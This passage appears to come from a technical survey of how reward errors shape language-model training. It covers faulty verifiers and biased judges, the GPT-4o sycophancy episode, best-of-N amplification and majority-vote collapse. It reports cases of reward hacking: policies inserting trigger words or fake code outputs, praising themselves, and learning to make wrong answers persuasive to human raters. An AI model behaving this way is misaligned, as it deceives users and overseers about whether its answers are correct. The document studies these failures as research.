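Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of systematic reward errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and used new problems at every step. The researchers then tested each policy on 500 more problems, sampling 16 answers to each.

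| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
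| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

At the start, the Qwen policy solved about a fifth of the problems, so about a fifth of its ordinary responses passed, while every response with the rewarded word passed. Training made the word more common, along with the kind of response that usually contains it. With "python" as the trigger, the policies learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. One such response to the sum above gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Once every response contained the word, they all passed, so every advantage was zero and the reward could not restore correct arithmetic.

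When the word "Certainly" earned the false reward, the policies opened their answers with it and otherwise reasoned as before. Their accuracy improved until nearly all responses passed, and then learning stalled. The false reward mainly stopped the Qwen policy from becoming reliable. It could still solve 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 91.0% after training with the correct verifier.

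A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can do more damage than one that makes more. When the researchers accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value, fewer wrong answers qualified than when they accepted both sides, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided error rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates. A verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer, only delayed training. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

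Some biases are also hard to exploit because the policy has trouble producing the responses they reward. When the verifier passed any response within a certain length range, the policies usually learned to exploit this only part of the time, and the bias only slowed training. The effect was stronger for a range near 300 tokens, the average response length reached under the correct verifier.

### Which triggers do damage?

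To explain why "python" and "Certainly" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They computed each response's advantage from the correct verifier and averaged it over the responses that contained the trigger. A positive value means that such responses tend to be better than the others in their group. The researchers then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's responses. Four of the runs illustrate the main outcomes:

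| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Common phrases that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse. For example, the policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers mostly disappeared.

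Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the damage depends on the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, and the four examples do not fit the multiplication rule. The product is about −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", but the first policy collapsed. The second did almost as well as a policy trained with the correct verifier, and better than the two policies with positive products.

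"Let me verify" disappeared even though the faulty verifier always rewarded it, probably because the policy learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread. Always passing is a large advantage when other responses pass only 20% of the time, but a small one when they pass 90% of the time. If the phrase is rare at first, its advantage may shrink before it becomes common.

The same reasoning explains the results when the verifier rewarded "python" only some of the time. At 80%, the policies learned much more slowly but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen policy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word at all, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Once honest answers pass more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than wrong answers that pass half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a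 low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from the correct verifier's rewards, so it can't depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the word.

To predict damage from the two factors, a developer needs to know which feature the verifier wrongly rewards and have correct scores for a sample of responses. The damage also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but only on this one arithmetic task.

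### Occasional access to a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier once every 10 steps turned most of the plateaus into delays, but the policies trained on "python" still collapsed, though slightly more slowly. Using it every second step prevented the collapse.

In most cases the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed every response, so it provided no useful training signal, and the policies improved only through the steps with the correct verifier. Accuracy recovered, but the policies still produced the trigger, which would be a more serious problem if it were flattery instead of a stray word.

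### Errors in real tests and judges

In these experiments, the same trick worked on every problem. Errors in real test suites are often specific to one problem, so exploiting them may teach the policy nothing it can use elsewhere. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied the natural errors in the tests for MBPP, the Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. They found that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and that false passes did not become more common over 800 steps.

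*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests how sharing errors across prompts affects training. Each of 64 prompts has exactly one wrong answer that earns reward, and the experiment varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate before training fixed. The paper reports that sharing errors can either increase or reduce how much the model exploits them.

Language-model judges can make the same error on almost any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve generic openings and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge approved. Nobody had planted these errors, so collapses like the one under "python" can also happen without an artificial setup.

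### How quickly does a policy find a judge's bias?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by GRPO with the 0.5-point bonuses described earlier. They tested four biases on each of two data sets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health questions). The judge favoured certain words, warm closing phrases, explicit self-praise or a rigid three-part structure. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the structure bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare in the policy's responses.

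The researchers considered exploitation to have started at the step when the biased and clean scores had clearly separated and the favoured feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also measured how the feature related to success over the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of finding it in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio below 1 means that the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

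| Data set and bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Test score, unbiased training | Test score, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 0.86 | 301 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
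| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

The test scores for the HealthBench policies come from the HealthBench evaluation, and those for the VerInstruct policies come from IFBench, a test of instruction following. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench.

The policy took longer to find a bias when the favoured feature was correlated with failure. The biases it found late also did the most damage, and self-praise left the policy well below its starting score on both tests. Egashira and colleagues' results show the same pattern, since triggers associated with wrong answers either died out or were disastrous. The evidence is only suggestive, because the policy exploited just six biases and the main comparison included one run of each. Developers still have reason not to treat a few hundred uneventful training steps as proof that a judge is safe.

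Once the policy discovers a bias, how fast it spreads depends partly on how easily the policy can produce the rewarded feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words, tone and self-praise each at least 95% of the time, but the three-part structure only 66% of the time. The structure also spread most slowly in training. Its share rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which may partly explain why the size of the bonus made little difference.

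Evaluating the policy with another judge may not reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the VerInstruct policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge model shared some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

### When people are the ones misled

Human raters can have exploitable biases too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people with limited time judged a policy's answers to difficult questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, they approved more of the answers, but the policy was no more accurate and had become better at making wrong answers convincing.

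A gold reward based on the raters' own labels would not reveal this bias. The researchers could detect it only because they had a separate way of knowing which answers were correct.

Xu interprets the result as a jump from truthful answers to persuasive ones, made possible by a reward that is nearly the same for both. That is plausible, but comparing a policy before and after training can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

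### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked favourable, although some testers had felt that something was wrong with the model's behaviour.

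The case shows that a model can pass a developer's usual checks and still be noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with raters' bias passing into the policy, since people may reward a reply for agreeing with them. But OpenAI made this diagnosis itself, after the event. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the thumbs-up signal or measured its bias. The signal might have been badly biased, or only slightly biased and given too much weight. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training from the same starting model, removing the signal in one run and changing only its weight in others.

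## Does choosing among sampled proposals amplify reward errors?

Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled responses amplifies reward errors, and drawing more samples amplifies them more. But selection is not generally worse than reinforcement learning. When the errors are random, about the same share of the apparent improvement is real under both methods. Selection is safer than reinforcement learning when overrated responses are rare and score far too high. It is more dangerous when an overrated response is already common and scores only slightly too high. Using the same reward model to train a policy and then to choose among its responses amplifies the errors further.

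A proposal-based method samples several responses to a prompt, called proposals. It selects or reweights them by reward, then uses the result or trains a model on it.

### How the methods use proposals

Best-of-N simply returns the highest-scoring of N proposals from the reference policy, so N sets the strength of optimisation. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each outcome. If no two responses have the same score, and F(y) is the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, then

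probability of returning y = F(y)^N − (F(y) − π_ref(y))^N

The first term is the probability that no proposal scores higher than y, and the second is the probability that every proposal scores lower than y. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so y's margin over the other proposals makes no difference.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N−1)/N, gives 0.64, 3.17 and 5.93 nats for N = 4, 64 and 1,024. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the N proposals are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long answers. But if a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 for N = 64. Published curves that use the formula may therefore overstate the KL for short answers.

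Best-of-N has to generate N responses for every one it returns. After rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model needs to generate only one. The developer draws proposals for a set of training prompts, keeps the best one for each (or all those that pass a check), and trains the model to imitate them. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-N outputs in this way. In distillation, the developer aims more precisely to train a model whose single response has the same distribution as the best of N. Some versions use the formula above with values of N that are not whole numbers.

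A model that copied best-of-N perfectly would reproduce its errors at the same rate. Real models generalise from their training examples, so they should learn little from an isolated scoring error but may learn a habit from an error that recurs across prompts. Imitating selected responses could therefore reduce the effect of random errors and increase the effect of systematic ones.

Importance weighting samples from all the proposals in proportion to their weights. If the proposals come from the reference policy, a weight of exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward and β is the KL penalty coefficient, approximates the ideal result of KL-regularised training. Soft best-of-N uses the same weights to sample one of the N proposals. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses how soft best-of-N behaves under overoptimisation.

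Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the responses are still unfinished. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The program keeps several partial responses, called particles, extends each with new text, and updates their weights. If the weights become too uneven, it resamples the particles, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights. It measures unevenness by the effective sample size, 1 / (sum of the squared weights). For example, four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of about 1.9, compared with 4 if the weights were equal.

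### Random errors make selection less efficient

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 64 responses has a score √2 × 2.34 = 3.31 above the mean on average. By Gao and colleagues' formula for independent noise, its true quality is on average half that far above the mean.

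| N | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

The gap between the proxy gain and the true gain widens from 0.73 to 2.30, but true quality keeps improving. At every N, the noisy scorer achieves 71% of the gain of a perfect one. A perfect scorer would need only about 13 proposals to match what the noisy one achieves with 64, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

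This result requires the errors to be independent of quality. They were not independent in Kwa and colleagues' example, where middling responses had large errors.

### A rare flaw can take over

Now suppose that 1% of proposals contain an invented quotation, and that the reward model scores all of these above all the others. Best-of-N then returns a response with an invented quotation whenever at least one of the N proposals has one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The share of returned responses with an invented quotation rises from 1% without selection to 3.9% at N = 4, 47% at N = 64 and over 99.9% at N = 1,024.

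An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this problem. If the reward model makes no other mistakes, it misranks two randomly chosen responses only when exactly one has the flaw. That happens in 2% of pairs, so a reward model with 98% ranking accuracy can still choose a flawed response almost every time at N = 1,024.

Raising the number of proposals, N, from 64 to 1,024 also can add only a little to the win rate, even by the reward model's own scores. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen response can outscore a fresh response from the reference policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 98.5% for N = 64 and 99.9% for N = 1,024. Over the same range, the share of answers with the flaw rises from about half to nearly all.

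The calculation is different for a pass/fail verifier, because a wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one. Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It then passes 26% of all answers, and 69% of those are correct. If best-of-N picks at random among the passing answers, its accuracy rises from 20% towards 69% as N grows. It never declines, because all passing answers get the same score.

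A developer who fine-tunes on every passing proposal gets the same 69% however many proposals are drawn, because drawing more adds training data without making the selection stricter. However, on a prompt that the policy answers correctly only 1% of the time, 92% of the answers that pass the same verifier would be wrong, compared with 99% before filtering. The developer may not want to train on these answers, especially if the wrong ones share a trick that also fools the verifier on other prompts.

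### Using the same reward twice

The reward can enter a proposal-based method at two points: when the model writes the proposals and when the method weights them. Suppose the proposals come from a policy that has already reached the KL-regularised optimum, so that it produces responses in proportion to π_ref × exp(r/β). If the developer then weights them by exp(r/β), the combined result is

π_ref × exp(r/β) × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(2r/β)

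This is the optimum for a coefficient of β/2, so the developer has in effect optimised twice as strongly as intended. In the two-response example, a bonus of 1.5 to the bad response gave it a probability of 73% at β = 0.5. Using the reward twice raises this to 88%.

The right weight for a proposal from a policy π_p is

(π_ref(y) / π_p(y)) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

The ratio cancels the preference already present in the proposals. Here it makes the two weights equal, so the bad response stays at 73%. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) includes the same ratio in its formula for sequential Monte Carlo. The ratio is needed whenever the proposals don't come from the reference policy.

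The corrected weights do not remove the error in the reward. An accurate reward would give the bad response a probability of only 12%, and careful sampling from the wrong target cannot lower it to that figure. Using the reward twice is not always harmful in itself. With a bonus of 0.5, it reduces the probability of the bad response from 27% to 12%. The danger is that the optimisation is stronger than the developer thinks, so a value of β that worked well in tests may no longer be safe.

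Applying best-of-N to a policy trained on the same reward model has a similar effect. If the trained policy gives the bad response 73% of the time, the highest-scoring of four proposals is bad 99.5% of the time. Choosing with a second reward model could avoid this, provided it doesn't overrate the same responses.

### How many proposals can a reward model support?

In the example of the invented quotation, the result got steadily worse as the number of proposals grew, but with too few proposals there may be no good response to choose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off using two quantities.

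The first is the reward model's error ε, where ε² is the average squared difference between the proxy reward and the true reward over the reference policy's own responses. The other is coverage, which measures how easily the reference policy produces the responses that one would like to obtain. For a desired policy π*, the coverage coefficient is

C = average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from π*

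A larger C means worse coverage. If the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and π* always answers correctly, giving each correct answer in the same relative proportion as the reference policy does, C is 10.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the amount by which best-of-N falls short of π* is at most

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

once N is large enough relative to C × log(1/ε). The first term shrinks as more proposals make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows because best-of-N can make the responses with the largest errors up to N times as likely.

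A single bad response can come close to this worst case. Let ε be 0.1 and N be 64, and suppose all the error comes from one response with probability 1/64, which the reward model overrates by 0.8. The average squared error is then 0.8²/64 = 0.01, which equals ε². If this response has the top score, best-of-64 returns it 63% of the time, so the average reward is overestimated by about 0.51, compared with the maximum of 0.8 given by the second term of the formula.

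The best N balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N can guarantee better scaling, but that another algorithm can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would produce a shortfall of 0.01 with that algorithm, instead of 0.046. No algorithm can guarantee a much smaller shortfall, because in the worst case every algorithm falls short by at least ¼√(C × ε²).

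Best-of-N can also achieve the better scaling if the maximum of π*/π_ref is small, not just the average. In the example with 10% correct answers, this ratio is 10 for every correct answer, so best-of-N is close to optimal if the developer chooses N well. But choosing N well requires knowing the reward model's error and the policy's coverage, which can both vary by prompt.

### A more cautious way to select

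Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of proposals from the strength of optimisation. It aims for a policy that weights each response from the reference policy by

max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β)

It first uses N proposals to find the value of λ that makes the average weight 1. It then goes through the proposals, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more proposals brings the result closer to this target but doesn't make the target more extreme.

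The weight rises linearly with the score, whereas the KL-regularised optimum uses an exponential. This makes a large difference when errors are rare. If 1% of responses are overrated at 1.5 and the rest score 1, then at β = 0.1 the exponential weights select an overrated response 60% of the time, but the linear weights do so only 6% of the time. If half of the responses are overrated, the linear weights at the same β select an overrated response every time, compared with 99.3% of the time for the exponential weights.

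The researchers tested the algorithm with four reward models. They drew 20,000 responses to each prompt, then repeatedly took smaller samples from these. The table shows the percentage change in the Phi-3-Mini language model's accuracy, relative to the reference policy, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 proposals per prompt.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
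|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N at this size did worse than not selecting at all. It still improved accuracy with the other three, and with the two strongest, the cautious method had no advantage over it. Many of the differences in the wider set of tests were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does well on such tasks.

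The comparison also favours their method, because they chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With OASST, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew, so a smaller N would have avoided much of the damage. The new method lets a developer use a large N without this decline, but the developer still needs a trusted measure of quality to choose β.

### Scoring unfinished responses

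Sequential Monte Carlo scores each partial response, and these scores can be wrong even if the reward for the complete response is right. The ideal score is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so Zhu and Lu ask how accurate an approximation must be.

The Bellman error measures the scoring function's accuracy. It is the mismatch between the score of a partial response and the average score of its possible continuations one step later. An error of ε means that these differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε at every step. A perfect scoring function has no mismatch, because the true value of a partial response is the average value of its possible continuations.

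Scoring errors partway through a response can cancel out. When the proposals come from the reference policy, the weight at each step is the new score divided by the previous one. If a partial response scores four times too high at one step and correctly at the next, its weight is four times too high at the first step and four times too low at the second. Multiplying the weights from all the steps leaves only the final score. But with few particles, copies of the overrated response may replace a better one before the score is corrected.

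More particles reduce this risk, and the number needed depends on the length of the response. For a response of T steps, Zhu and Lu prove that the computation needed grows only as a power of T if ε is no larger than about 1/T. With larger errors, the worst-case computation grows at least in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, this factor is about 2 at ε = 0.01, 570 at ε = 0.1 and 190,000 at ε = 0.2. A scoring function that works well over 10 steps may therefore be almost useless over 100.

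Another method uses less compute by writing only one response, with the scores guiding each step and no later correction. After T steps, the probability of any outcome differs from its target by at most 2Tε. Keeping that limit below 0.1 for a 100-step response would require ε to be under 0.0005. Zhu and Lu also analyse a way to fix the remaining error by writing new complete responses and accepting or rejecting each based on a comparison with the current one.

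None of these guarantees covers errors in the reward for the complete response, because that reward defines the target. In the two-response example, sampling with unlimited particles would still produce the bad response 73% of the time. The theory establishes when an approximate score is good enough to sample from the proxy's optimum, but not whether that optimum is good.

### Selection and reinforcement learning at the same KL

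Comparing methods at the same KL divergence prevents one from looking safer only because it optimised less. The theoretical comparison uses the ideal KL-regularised policy, which by definition has the highest average proxy reward possible at its KL. A real policy-gradient run only approximates this policy.

With normally distributed random error, the ideal policy and best-of-N amplify errors equally. At the same KL divergence of 3.17 nats, the ideal policy raises the proxy reward by 3.56 and true quality by 1.78, while best-of-64 raises them by 3.31 and 1.66. The ideal policy gains slightly more, but in both cases true quality rises by half as much as the proxy reward.

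When a flaw is rare, the answer depends on how much the reward model overrates flawed responses. Suppose the scores of responses without the flaw are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the 1% of responses with it all score just above 1. Best-of-64 returns a flawed response 47% of the time, compared with 42% for the ideal policy at the same KL. The ideal policy's rate rises to 68% if the flawed responses score 1.1, and to 78% if they score 2. Best-of-64 stays at 47% in all three cases because it depends only on how the responses rank, not on how far apart their scores are.

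That same indifference to the size of the lead can make selection worse when the reward model slightly overrates a common response. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs an example with five possible responses and calculates the results exactly. In one version, the highest scores go to two poor responses that the reference policy produces only 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. In the other, a worthless response that it produces half the time scores 0.90, narrowly ahead of the best response at 0.85. Wahi follows each method separately as optimisation gets stronger, but the figures also allow a comparison at equal KL:

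| Overrated responses | KL (nats) | N | True reward, best-of-N | True reward, ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1.11 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Rare | 2.95 | 64 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Common | 0.17 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Common | 0.49 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The true reward starts at 0.31. With the rare error, it rises and then falls under both best-of-N and exponential weighting, and the two methods give nearly the same true reward at each KL. With the common error, both methods lower the true reward from the start, but best-of-N lowers it faster. This is because a lead of 0.05 has the same effect as any other lead in best-of-N, while exponential weighting leaves the best response more probability when its score is close to the highest score.

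Policies with the same KL from the initial policy can differ in their exposure to reward errors. Wahi illustrates this with three initially equally likely responses, all worthless, one of which the reward model scores at 1 and the others at 0. If a policy gives one of the others a probability of 70% and the overrated response 15%, its KL is 0.28 nats and the reward model overestimates its reward by 0.15. If a policy instead raises the overrated response from 33% to 40%, its KL is only 0.013 nats, but the reward model overestimates its reward by 0.40.

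Mathematical work suggests that best-of-N and KL-constrained optimization become more alike as responses get longer. Beirami and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-N approaches the best possible trade-off between reward and KL as response length grows. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives a formula for the KL per unit of length between best-of-N and the KL-constrained optimum. However, a good trade-off for the proxy reward does not guarantee a good one for true quality.

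Best-of-N often does better in practice than the theory would suggest. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which it achieved higher win rates at a given KL than KL-regularised reinforcement learning. In one of them, by Gao and colleagues, the two methods differed much less at equal proxy reward than at equal KL. In practice, reinforcement learning probably changes the policy in ways that increase KL without increasing proxy reward, so part of best-of-N's advantage at equal KL may come from using KL more efficiently rather than from greater resistance to reward errors.

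Aouad and colleagues removed this difference by applying best-of-N and exponential weighting to the same sampled responses. As the training data increased, the best gold reward grew in almost the same way under both methods, but they compared each method at its own best strength, not at equal KL.

Selection also avoids some errors because it can only return responses the reference policy has generated. This may be why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models worked well for best-of-N but not for PPO. The same restriction makes selection less useful when the reference policy almost never solves a problem. A few dozen proposals will then rarely include a solution, while reinforcement learning may build up the ability over many steps.

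Proposal-based methods can still compete with trained policies on some tasks without changing the model. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report that their version of sequential Monte Carlo reached 87.8% on the coding benchmark HumanEval and 78.4% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, and outperformed both best-of-N and GRPO. However, these accuracy results don't show which method a flawed reward would harm less at the same KL.

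## Does a reward model become less reliable as the language model changes?

A reward model often becomes less reliable as training changes the language model it scores. In one experiment, a fixed reward source ranked 72% of response pairs correctly early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. Adding true outcomes for the language model's newer responses kept its accuracy above 60%. Some other reward sources stayed accurate without this addition, though only a few experiments have measured accuracy during training.

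### Why new responses are harder to score

Training moves the language model towards high-scoring responses, which may be unlike the earlier models' responses that the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as covariate shift, where a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training data. The shift matters most when the reward model can't express the true reward exactly, because its training then finds the best approximation for the old responses, and a different one may suit the new responses better.

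For example, suppose an answer x hundred words long has quality 2x − x², which is highest at 100 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the answers in its data average 50 words and are spread evenly around that length, the best line has a slope of +1, so longer answers always score higher. If they average 150 words, the slope is −1. Collecting more answers of the same lengths would not change either line. This is why the paper concludes that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training.

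In this example, the policy would stop at the right length if its developers kept refitting the reward model to the policy's current answers, because the slope falls to +0.2 when answers average 90 words and to zero when they average 100.

### How repeated selection compounds an error

Even an error that the reward model makes on familiar responses can have a larger effect with each round of selection and training. If 1% of responses contain an invented quotation and these always get the top score, one round of best-of-64 raises their share to 47%. If the policy then learns to reproduce the selected responses exactly and the developer draws 64 proposals from it, the chance that none has the flaw is 0.53^64, or about 10^−18. After two rounds, practically every selected response therefore contains an invented quotation.

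If the language model learns exactly from each round and the reward model stays the same, k rounds of best-of-N have the same effect as one round of best-of-N^k. Two rounds with 64 proposals each are equivalent to choosing the best of 4,096 proposals. A smaller N only postpones the problem. With four proposals per round, the share rises to 3.9%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds.

Real training usually departs from these assumptions. The table shows how three departures would change the share of flawed responses at N = 64.

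| Training procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact learning from the selected responses | 47.4% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Half the training data comes from the reference policy | 24.2% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| The policy moves only halfway to the selected distribution | 24.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| All proposals come from the reference policy | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

Mixing in old data limits how far the flaw can spread, while imperfect learning only slows its spread. Developers sometimes restart each round from the reference policy's parameters. This helps little if the restarted model imitates responses selected from the latest policy's proposals, because every earlier round of selection has already shaped those proposals. Drawing the proposals from the reference policy stops the compounding, but it gives up the main benefit of training in rounds, which is that better policies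 produce better proposals.

### From filtered solutions to self-rewarding models

Language models have trained on their own selected outputs since at least 2022. In STaR, a model writes solutions to problems with known answers and trains on the ones that reach the right answer. The process then repeats with the improved model. ReST, from 2023, uses a similar cycle but filters outputs with a reward model. Iterative preference optimisation trains on comparisons instead of imitating selected outputs. In each round, the current policy writes several responses, a scorer picks better and worse ones, and the policy trains on these pairs, often with DPO.

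In self-rewarding training, introduced in 2024, the policy scores its own responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) credits this method with improving both the model's ability to follow instructions and its ability to judge responses. The scorer therefore changes along with the policy, but it receives no new information about which responses are actually good. If the model wrongly treats a certain kind of answer as correct, it can generate that answer, score it highly and become more confident in it.

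### When the policy's own votes become the reward

Majority voting is a simple form of self-scoring that makes this drift easy to measure. The policy answers a problem several times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that under idealised conditions the policy ends up giving only the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it was right.

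The proof uses the standard formula for KL-regularised training. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), and each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. At β = 1, a policy that initially gives the majority answer 40% of the time gives it 64% of the time after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition benchmarks, the model initially did as well as or better than one trained with correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that matched the ones an answer key would have given, also fell. In one such run, according to Gupta and Joshi, it dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to around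 1,000 steps but did not prevent it.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. When the majority answer to a problem is right, every reward is correct. When it is wrong, the only responses rewarded incorrectly are those that give the majority answer or the correct answer, and these are few as long as the policy's answers are scattered. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. If that policy came to give the majority answer every time, reward accuracy would fall to 37%, even though no majority answer had changed.

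That can't be the whole explanation, because in another run, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell nearly to zero by step 200. The majority answer must have become wrong even on problems where it had been right, and the proof assumes this can't happen. He and colleagues tested that assumption by training on single problems, where the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to over 98% without the answer changing. But when a model trains on thousands of problems, an update on one can presumably change the answers to others.

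Their experiments with smaller data sets support this explanation. Policies trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did. Training on 32 problems remained stable even when the researchers chose problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and it still improved the policy on other problems. The amount of drift seems to matter more here than the number of wrong labels. The starting model also matters. A Llama-3.1-8B base model collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already been trained on another model's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

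### Better writers make less obvious mistakes

A fixed verifier can also lose accuracy as the language model improves, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

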